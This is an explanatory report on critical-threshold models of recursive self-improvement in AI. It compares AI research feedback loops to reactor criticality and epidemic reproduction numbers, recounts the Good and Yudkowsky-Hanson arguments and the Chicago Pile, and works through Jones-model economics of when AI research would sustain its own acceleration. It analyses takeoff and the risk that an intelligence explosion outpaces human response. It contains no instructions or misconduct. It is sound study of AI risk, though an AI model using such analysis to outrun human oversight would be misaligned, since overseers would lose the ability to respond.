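# Critical-threshold models of recursive self-improvement and the quiet period before the threshold

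## What a critical threshold is, and what it would mean for AI

A critical threshold is the point at which a process that feeds on its own results stops fading out and begins to grow by itself. Nuclear chain reactions and epidemics both have one. Some writers think AI research does too. AI systems already help researchers build better AI systems. Past the threshold, these writers argue, each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement of the same size, and progress would compound without any more people or computer chips. Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each contributed to this idea. It matters in practice because a process just below the threshold can look much like one just above it, so governments and companies that wait for dramatic results before they act might wait too long.

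### Counting a chain reaction

If 100 events of any kind each cause 0.9 further events on average, and those events do the same, the 100 cause about 90, which cause about 81, which cause about 73. The expected number falls to about 35 after ten rounds and about one half after fifty, so the chain eventually dies out. However long it runs, the expected total, including the original 100, is no more than 1,000.

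If each event now causes 1.1 others, the 100 events cause 110, which cause 121, then 133. The tenth round has about 260 events, the fiftieth nearly 12,000 and the hundredth about 1.4 million. In the arithmetic this growth never ends, though a real chain stops when it runs out of material. If each event causes exactly one other, the count stays at 100 indefinitely.

The chain in which ten events cause nine dies out, and the chain in which ten cause eleven keeps growing, yet a single step looks much the same in both. If each chain starts with 100 events, an observer who sees only the first round has 90 events to compare with 110.

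The outcome depends on a number called the loop strength. For AI, this is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces through the feedback loop, after accounting for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A loop is subcritical if its strength is below one and supercritical if its strength is above one. The critical threshold is the point at which the strength passes one.

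Loop strength alone does not determine how long growth takes. At a strength of 1.1, the number of events per round doubles about every seven rounds, which is less than two months if a round takes a week and more than three and a half years if a round takes half a year. The time that one trip round the loop takes is called the generation time, a term that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, borrows for AI from the study of populations, diseases and chain reactions. The essay's examples vary widely. Designing a successor to the ultraviolet process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months. A system can redesign its own scaffold, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, in seconds.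 The fastest of these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the essay predicts that they would soon run out of gains if nothing else improved.

### The same number in reactors and epidemics

Nuclear engineers call this number the multiplication factor, or *k*. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines it as the ratio of the neutrons in one generation to the neutrons in the generation before. When an atom of fuel splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Others escape from the core or are absorbed without causing a split. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* defines a chain reaction as self-sustaining when the neutrons released at least equal those lost through escape or such absorption. Operators routinely make a reactor slightly supercritical, with *k* just above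 one, to raise its power, then bring *k* back to one when it reaches the level they want.

*k* is therefore a net figure that describes the whole arrangement, not only the fuel. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, distinguishes between the value for an infinitely large core, where no neutrons can leak out, and the value for a real core. The same fuel can be subcritical in a small pile and supercritical in a large one.

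In an epidemic, the corresponding number is the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. Its value at the start of an outbreak, when everyone is still susceptible, is *R*₀. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains that if *R*₀ is above one, cases grow exponentially, with *R*₀ⁿ infections in the *n*th generation. This is the same calculation as in the counting example, but starting with one infection instead of 100 events. The commentary adds that an outbreak that begins with a single case may die out by chance even when the odds favour growth, and that *R*₀ depends on how people meet as well as on the germ.

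Epidemiologists also use a reproduction number for a specific date, because the number changes during an outbreak. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* separates this effective number from *R*₀ for that reason. Any threshold model of AI likewise needs to let loop strength change over time. A laboratory could raise its loop strength by giving AI systems more of the work or by removing a bottleneck, and the strength could fall again as good ideas become harder to find. Most of the dispute about AI is over how loop strength changes rather than its value on any one day.

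### How AI can feed AI research

Suppose a model finds a way to train its successor with 10% less computation. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. The developer can now train a somewhat more capable system on the chips it already owns. That system is a better research assistant, and it finds further savings. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this the core feedback loop. They ask how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces in the next generation of models, much as an engineer asks how many further fissions each fission causes in a pile of uranium.

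Several things act as the leakage. The easiest savings come first, so later ones take more effort. New ideas need testing on chips, and having more ideas doesn't make chips less scarce. Some steps may need a human researcher's judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, and if AI systems can't supply it, those researchers will become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also list shortages of data and training compute.

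Small parts of the loop have existed for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites AI-designed training procedures from 2016 and a faster method of matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, from 2022. More recently, AI systems have written code for their successors and run experiments. *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds two routes besides software, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. There is also a financial loop, because better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that feedback across research fields and feedback through the economy reinforce each other, and that together they can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

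Unlike in the simple counting example, progress in AI continues when the loop is subcritical, because people keep having ideas and factories keep delivering chips. Only the chain of consequences from any one improvement dies away. Above the threshold, acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that progress could speed up even with the number of researchers and the supply of compute held fixed.

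### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Writers on AI usually call the process recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase in conflicting ways. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists behind the 2026 paper distinguish these uses. Some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. The broad sense is the most useful here, so in this report recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the research that makes later AI better, whether or not people remain involved. This is already happening, but that does not establish how strong the loop is.

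"Intelligence explosion" is similarly ambiguous. It usually means very rapid growth in AI capability, driven by AI's own contribution to AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a much narrower mathematical definition, reserving the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Growth can be fast enough to overwhelm a government and still be far from meeting that definition.

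Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. On the fast view, this transition would be abrupt relative to society's ability to respond. People who hold the gradual view expect years of visible acceleration first, with each year's systems bringing in more revenue and causing more change than the previous year's. Growth may eventually become just as rapid on the gradual view, so the two views mainly disagree about how much of it people would see coming.

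A threshold does not settle that disagreement. If loop strength rose from 0.8 to 1.1 over ten years, everyone might see AI progress speed up along the way, but if the same rise took a few months, the change could come with little notice. Progress could also be dangerously fast without a threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if AI only sped up research tenfold, without changing the shape of the growth curve, the world would still have to absorb a decade's progress each year.

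### Human-level AI, full automation and the threshold

Discussions of takeoff often treat three events as one: AI reaching human level, AI systems taking over all of AI research, and loop strength rising above 1. Each makes the others more likely, but none guarantees another.

A human-level AI system could match human researchers without replacing them, because it costs more to run than they do, companies adopt it slowly, or the law requires people to stay in charge. Cunningham and colleagues partly account for this by defining AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, whether or not anyone automates it. A system could also run an entire AI laboratory and still be poor at much of what people do elsewhere. AI systems learn most readily where a computer can check the answer. Improvements to an algorithm are unusually easy to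 check, since the new version either runs faster or doesn't, while a computer can't check in this way how well someone teaches a class or settles a labour dispute.

People most often confuse the threshold with full automation, but AI systems could do all the research without crossing it. Suppose each 10% improvement in these systems produces only a 6% improvement in their successors. That 6% then produces 3.6%, and so on, with the gains shrinking until they total about 25%. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that growing difficulty or a bottleneck can prevent one even when machines do all the work.

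One serious argument for Good's view is that automation could greatly expand the research workforce. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems, and the GovAI paper estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, since AI can be copied and run in parallel. That would speed up research a great deal, but the acceleration would sustain itself only if the improvements those systems found led to still larger ones.

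The threshold could also come before full automation. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without growth in the human workforce, which could happen while people still do some of the work. A laboratory whose thousand researchers still chose every experiment could be supercritical if each better model increased what those researchers achieved by a large enough amount. It might not stay supercritical for long, because the steps left to people would eventually limit the rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

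AI could cross the threshold before reaching human level. The core loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems might then improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at messier work.

According to the GovAI paper, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. This figure measures progress toward full automation but not loop strength, which depends on how much that work improves the next systems.

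### The two claims at issue

Threshold accounts of AI make two claims, and a person may accept one without the other.

One claim is that AI has a critical threshold, meaning that loop strength can rise above one and stay there long enough to matter before the room for improvement runs out. The claim is false if growing difficulty and scarce chips keep loop strength below one however capable the systems become. It is nearly false if loop strength rises above one only in brief spurts.

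The other claim is that progress before the threshold looks ordinary. A threshold could exist without this being true, and denying it is a large part of the gradual view. If the feedback loop strengthened slowly, measured progress would speed up for years before the threshold. Progress would look ordinary only if the feedback stayed weak for most of the approach or strengthened quickly near the end. Secrecy could produce a similar appearance. In Field (2026), *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. The evidence already in public is also ambiguous. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see researchers' present use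 of AI as the early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as another useful tool, like the spreadsheet when it replaced paper.

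## The argument from the atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

### Turing's question and Good's answer

Turing (1950) compared thinking to a chain reaction in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He was responding to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He granted that a person might put an idea into a machine and get a response that soon fades, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Similarly, when an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor, is too small, a neutron that enters from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

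Turing thought human minds differed in a similar way. Most are subcritical, he wrote, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smaller number are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but didn't answer, and he described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. His chain reaction also differs from the one at issue in AI research, because the ideas multiply without improving the mind that produces them.

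Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the missing step, a machine that could design a better machine. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined building the first such machine for perhaps $100 million and concluded that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to this lecture.

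Good also made an early prediction of a quiet period in the lecture. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to "the critical size". He thought the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he expected it to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. AI systems have since become useful in everyday work, so either Good's guess was wrong or the threshold is close. We can't tell which from their usefulness alone.

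The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

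The definition alone doesn't justify "unquestionably", since the gains could still shrink from one machine to the next. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, so his prediction that such a machine would set off an explosion wasn't tested.

### The Chicago Pile

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether AI could improve itself very quickly, an outcome they called "foom". Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In one of them, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky told the story of the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

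Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in 1942 under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives its contents as 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium oxide. The workers stacked these in layers and used wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to suppress the reaction. By 2 December they had finished layer 57, where Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold.

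That day the team pulled the last rod out in steps, and after each step but the final one the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* describes how withdrawing the rod one foot at 2:50 p.m. nearly jammed the counters and sent the recording pen off the paper. The operators had to change the scale, yet the pile was still subcritical. At 3:25 Fermi asked for another foot and correctly predicted that the trace would keep climbing instead of levelling off.

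Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives the pile a *k* of about 1.0006 with every absorber removed. On average, 10,000 neutrons in one generation led to 10,006 in the next. Yudkowsky compared this with a *k* of 0.9994, at which 10,000 neutrons lead to 9,994. The number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations at the first value and halves in about as many at the second.

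The length of the run is less certain. According to Yudkowsky's post, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which the supplement calculates as a 16,000-fold increase. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile ran critical for only 4.5 minutes, at about half a watt. The two figures may cover different periods, since the longer one could include the climb to that power. If the growth lasted only 4.5 minutes, doubling every two minutes would have multiplied the intensity by less than five.

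Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting atom almost at once, but a few emerge from the fragments seconds later. If *k* was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes, the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second, far longer than it would have with prompt neutrons alone. The late neutrons contributed roughly 0.0065 of the total *k*, so the prompt neutrons alone gave a value of about 0.994 and could not sustain the chain reaction. If the total had risen above about 1.0065, they could have sustained it alone. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, explains that the number of neutrons would then double in a small fraction of a second. Fermi's team therefore had to consider two thresholds less than 1% apart, and only the lower one was safe to cross.

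### From the pile to AI

Yudkowsky called the analogy with self-improving AI inexact and left it to his readers to work out. Assembled from his posts and Good's essays, the argument has four premises:

1. Capability is an input to improving capability, so a more capable AI system is better at AI research.
2. Loop strength rises as capability rises.
3. Loop strength starts below one and later passes one.
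4. Nothing else that an observer can measure needs to change at that moment.

### Does capability improve capability?

Good reports an early economic objection from B. V. Bowden, who argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this. Bowden's objection is weaker now that developers can copy a trained system, which no one can do with a brain.

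Hanson accepted that tools help people make better tools, but doubted that one group could carry out the whole cycle of improvement by itself. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would privately use a set of tools to improve one another until the company could enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson saw little sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

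Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. On this view, the self-improvement loop runs through the whole economy, and any one project supplies a small part of it and relies on others for the rest. He also expected information to leak between competitors, as it had during the spread of farming and industry, which would make it harder for one group to pull far ahead.

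Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because a better mouse helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain, while a better AI design improves the designer. He proposed a factor called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AI systems would build on earlier successes more than human tool teams do.

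Engelbart's case shows that a skilled team can set out to build a self-improving loop and end up with a weak one. It is poor evidence about tools that do the research themselves, because Engelbart's tools never did. Hanson's point about the economy has held up better. AI companies buy chips they didn't design and get money from customers and investors, so the loop inside a company could be subcritical while the loop through the whole economy is supercritical. Growth could still be very rapid, but a single project would find it harder to keep the gains to itself.

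### Does the loop get stronger?

Making a pile larger raises its *k*, but it is less obvious why loop strength should rise with an AI system's capability. Yudkowsky's explanation was insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. An AI system that could work on AI theory might find such insights about its own design, and he expected its progress to jump when it gained that ability.

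Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and he saw no reason to think natural selection had sped up since. He guessed instead that one improvement in the human line had opened the way to the next. The ability to model other minds, for instance, might have led to language, and language to politics, where cleverness was an advantage. If that is right, returns on better brains did not fall sharply as brains improved. He acknowledged that this evidence was weak, since the sequence was a guess and a single case, produced by a process very different from human thought.

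Growing difficulty works in the other direction, so the premise holds only if systems gain research ability faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's 1965 paragraph and recasts the argument as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve that ability. The return might be high at one level of capability and low at the next. This framing is better than Good's because it allows for the possibility that each round of self-improvement yields less than the last. Yudkowsky called the subject "an open problem", whereas Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

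### Does its strength pass one?

A loop can keep strengthening without ever reaching the threshold of one. For example, its strength could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.8, then approach 0.9 in ever smaller steps. Similarly, if a reactor's *k* would be below one even in an infinitely large core, adding layers will never make the pile critical. The AI counterpart of that infinite-core *k* is the strength the loop would have if AI systems did all the research. Neither Good's essays nor the Chicago story shows that this strength is above one.

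Hanson thought history gave reason for doubt. Tools often go through bursts of mutual improvement, but the bursts usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong set of cases. He considered even farming too low a standard and compared AI with the first animal brains and the first human brains. Their conclusions depend largely on which cases they chose. Yudkowsky's examples, which are changes to the thing that does the inventing rather than new tools, are impressive, but there are too few of them to support a confident estimate.

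They also disagreed about how to reason from past cases. Hanson, who titled one of his posts "Abstraction, Not Analogy", thought an analogy was no substitute for general concepts that people had already tested on other cases, and he took his own concepts from research on economic growth. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky asked whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" was a sound category to reason from. Hanson answered that he was relying on the growth literature, not on an arbitrary list of events.

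Some readers used the Chicago story against Yudkowsky. One commenter, Tyrrell, pointed out that Fermi had made a precise prediction from a powerful model, and thought Hanson was closer to doing that than Yudkowsky was. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model either. The second commenter seems right. The story shows that a smooth change in one quantity can produce a sharp change in behaviour, but it is almost no help in judging whether AI research has a threshold. In 2008 neither side had measured the returns that would settle the question.

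### Would anyone notice?

On 2 December, the crossing looked unremarkable. The team moved the rod one foot and the count rose, as had happened 35 minutes earlier. Fermi timed the rise for a minute and did some calculations. Atomic Archive lists the official time as 3:36, eleven minutes after he gave the order. The first supercritical pile produced about half a watt, and the Nuclear Museum puts its later maximum at only 200 watts. The power output alone gave no reason to think much had happened.

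But someone watching the neutron counters would have had plenty of warning, because the counters had already gone off the scale while the pile was subcritical. Smyth also describes measurements during construction that let the builders predict where the critical point would come. Critics of fast takeoff make a related point about AI. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, argues that slightly less capable versions of any powerful system should come first and have visible effects.

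Defenders of a quiet period can answer that Fermi's team knew which quantity to watch. For AI that quantity is loop strength, which ordinary capability tests don't measure. This is a fair reply, but it means the approach is quiet only by some measures. Fermi's team could easily foresee the crossing in Chicago from neutron counts, even though it was hard to detect from power output. How quiet the approach to an AI threshold would be depends partly on whether anyone finds and publishes a measure equivalent to the neutron count.

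### Where the analogy breaks

Neutrons don't get harder to multiply as the reaction continues, because a pile running at half a watt uses up almost none of its uranium in a few minutes. Unlike neutrons, AI improvements also lack a natural common unit, since a faster way to multiply matrices and a better way to choose training data are different kinds of things. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and did not expect AI to grow as smoothly or predictably as the reaction in a uranium pile. He still thought that, at a broad enough scale, one could ask about an AI's average multiplication factor. Algorithmic efficiency now provides a partial common unit, since it measures very different improvements by the computing power they save.

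The pile's *k* also followed from measured physics, but early estimates were still off. Smyth notes that the pile succeeded when only partly complete because experiments had led its designers to underestimate *k*. The supplement on the Chicago Pile adds the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the expected force because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. AI research has no theory of comparable precision. The supplement argues that this makes the danger greater, since no one can calculate where the threshold lies. That is a sound reason for caution if a threshold exists, but the lack of theory also leaves it uncertain whether one does.

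Another difference could make AI either more or less dangerous than the pile. Fermi changed *k* by moving a rod, and the growing number of neutrons did not raise it further. In threshold accounts of AI, each improvement can strengthen the loop that produced it. The supplement describes a similar hypothetical in Chicago, where an unknown effect raises *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiply, faster than anyone can respond. But if improvements mainly use up the easy gains, the loop would weaken as it ran, and AI would be safer than the comparison suggests.

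Finally, nothing guarantees that AI research has an equivalent of delayed neutrons. Long training runs and chip production slow the loop today, but AI systems could come to rely on them less. The loop would most resemble a pile running on prompt neutrons alone if each of its fastest steps, such as a system rewriting its own scaffold, led to more than one further improvement without waiting for the slow steps. Forethought's essay predicts that the fast steps alone would quickly run out of gains. If that is wrong, people would have much less time to respond than Fermi did.

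## The condition under which AI research sustains its own acceleration

The closest thing AI research has to a formula for *k* comes from the economics of innovation. It relates the pace of improvement to research effort and to how much researchers have already discovered. It gives an exact condition for the threshold, but its inputs are uncertain.

### The Jones model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, it takes this form:

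dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and R is research effort. The formula leaves out a constant that only sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ/A^β. More effort raises this rate, and higher efficiency usually lowers it.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers try the same ideas or get in each other's way.

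The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a further 1% improvement always takes the same work. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. A negative β would mean ideas get easier to find.

When β is positive and effort stays constant, growth slows. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. A field can avoid the slowdown by expanding its research effort. Growth is steady when efficiency rises by λ/β percent for every 1% increase in effort, and λ/β is called the return to research. A field with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1 has a return of 0.5, so its effort must grow by 10% a year for its efficiency to rise by 5% a year.

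### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and the developer's stock of chips is fixed. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which look for further improvements. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the simplest model of recursive self-improvement.

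Research effort is now proportional to A, so A can replace R in the formula. The speed of improvement becomes A^λ × A^(1 − β), or A^(1 + λ − β), and the percentage growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

AI research sustains its own acceleration when the return to research is above one. A 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more research effort, which eventually yields a further gain of λ/β percent, so λ/β is the loop strength in this simple case.

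Better technology lets AI systems do work that they couldn't do before, so the assumption that efficiency only increases the number of copies is crude. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two effects separately. One raises research input per unit of compute, and the other shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of growth on each side of the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

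In the subcritical case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which take two AI researchers three months to write. The third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. In the formula, λ is 1 and β is about 1.58, which gives a return of 0.63.

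In the supercritical case, each doubling of efficiency takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, so β is about 0.58 and the return is 1.7. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. The times shrink so quickly that all later doublings, however many, fit within eight months of the start, which taken literally means that efficiency becomes infinite by then.

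That follows from the mathematics and is not a forecast. Forethought expects returns to fall as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, and no one knows how far away that limit is.

More cautious assumptions give a slower explosion. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32 for software, which gives a return of 1.25. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took six months, each later doubling would take about 5% less time than the one before. The tenth would take 3.6 months, and the ten doublings together would raise efficiency about a thousandfold in just under four years. If β were 0.48 instead, the tenth doubling would take nearly ten months, and the same gain would take six and a half years.

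The return determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 also give a return of 1.25, yet each doubling would then take 13% less time than the last, and the tenth would take less than two months. Severe duplication among AI researchers could therefore make an explosion much slower without preventing it.

### Why this threshold differs from a reactor's

In a subcritical reactor with no outside source of neutrons, the neutron count falls. In subcritical AI research, efficiency doesn't fall, because developers keep the better algorithms they have found. Its growth rate falls instead. The whole comparison shifts by one step:

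| Loop strength | Neutrons in a reactor | Algorithmic efficiency, with outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Die away | Rises at a falling percentage rate |
| Exactly one | Stay constant | Grows exponentially |
| Above one | Grow exponentially | Grows at a rising percentage rate |

Exponential progress in AI does not show that the loop has reached the threshold of one, because below that threshold growth fades only if outside inputs stop rising. Those inputs have been rising quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year. Even a weak loop can produce steady exponential progress while inputs grow this fast.

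Acceleration of the kind in the bottom row has happened before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the example of the human population, in which more people could farm more land and invent better ways of farming it. The population was about 200 million in the year 0, and its successive doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed as birth rates have fallen, so this loop did not stay above one either.

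### Adding up the loops

AI research contains several feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues combine them using elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities of the steps within each loop, then add the products for all the loops. If the total is above one, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. The threshold is one because the percentage growth rate increases only if the speed of improvement rises by more than 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency.

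The baseline model has two loops. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − β in the Jones model. The other, the core feedback loop, runs through AI capability.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, each 1% gain in efficiency makes AI systems 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.2%. The core loop is then 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.8, so growth fades. If AI systems became more useful to researchers and the 0.2% rose to 0.35%, the core loop would be 0.7 and the total 1.1, so growth would no longer fade.

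Loop strength measures the same thing after allowing for rising difficulty. It is the core loop divided by β. In the example, β is 0.6, so loop strength rises from about 0.67 to about 1.17. The two measures always cross 1 at the same time.

This condition doesn't include general ability, so the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms could accelerate on their own. The broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy would lag if each further gain in efficiency improved them less than the last, perhaps because the data needed to teach them were scarce. A laboratory could then be supercritical by the formula while most employers noticed little change.

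Elasticities can also change, which is how Cunningham and colleagues explain growth spurts. In their example, a system depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts one algorithm's share to a tenth, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Cutting that share to zero would raise the factor only to 2. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

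### Money and chips

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. The same rule applies to the financial loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. In the example with a loop strength of 0.67, suppose that 1% more capability brings in 0.2% more revenue, all of which goes into training compute. If 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, the financial loop adds 0.4 and brings the total to 1.07. The combined system is then supercritical, even though each loop would fade on its own.

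The financial loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and chip factories. It is also less automatic than the arithmetic suggests, because it currently depends heavily on investors' expectations, which could change. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors supply most of the money the companies spend.

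*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends the analysis to linked fields of research, such as software and chip design. Each field has an elasticity for its effect on itself and one for its effect on each of the others. The test then uses the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself. Suppose software and hardware research each have an elasticity of 0.6 for their effect on themselves and 0.5 for their effect on each other. Neither is above the threshold alone, but the eigenvalue is 1.1, so together they accelerate.

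In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. The authors call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure depends on its assumptions. The more robust finding is that a study of software alone can miss a threshold that the wider network has already crossed.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, assuming that AI has taken over the work and that no law or human bottleneck intervenes. They give about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where robots could build more robots. For all three together, they give 90%. These figures are judgements from a note they call rough, but the ranking makes sense because two robots can build about twice as much as one, while a second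 researcher may only repeat the first one's work. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, since they involve factories.

### Estimates of the return to research

The return to research can be estimated before full automation, while people still do the work. When growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

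Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made such estimates for several kinds of software. They had the best data for computer chess, where the return was 0.825, below the threshold. Their results for four other fields were higher but much less precise:

| Field | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
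| Solvers for logical puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

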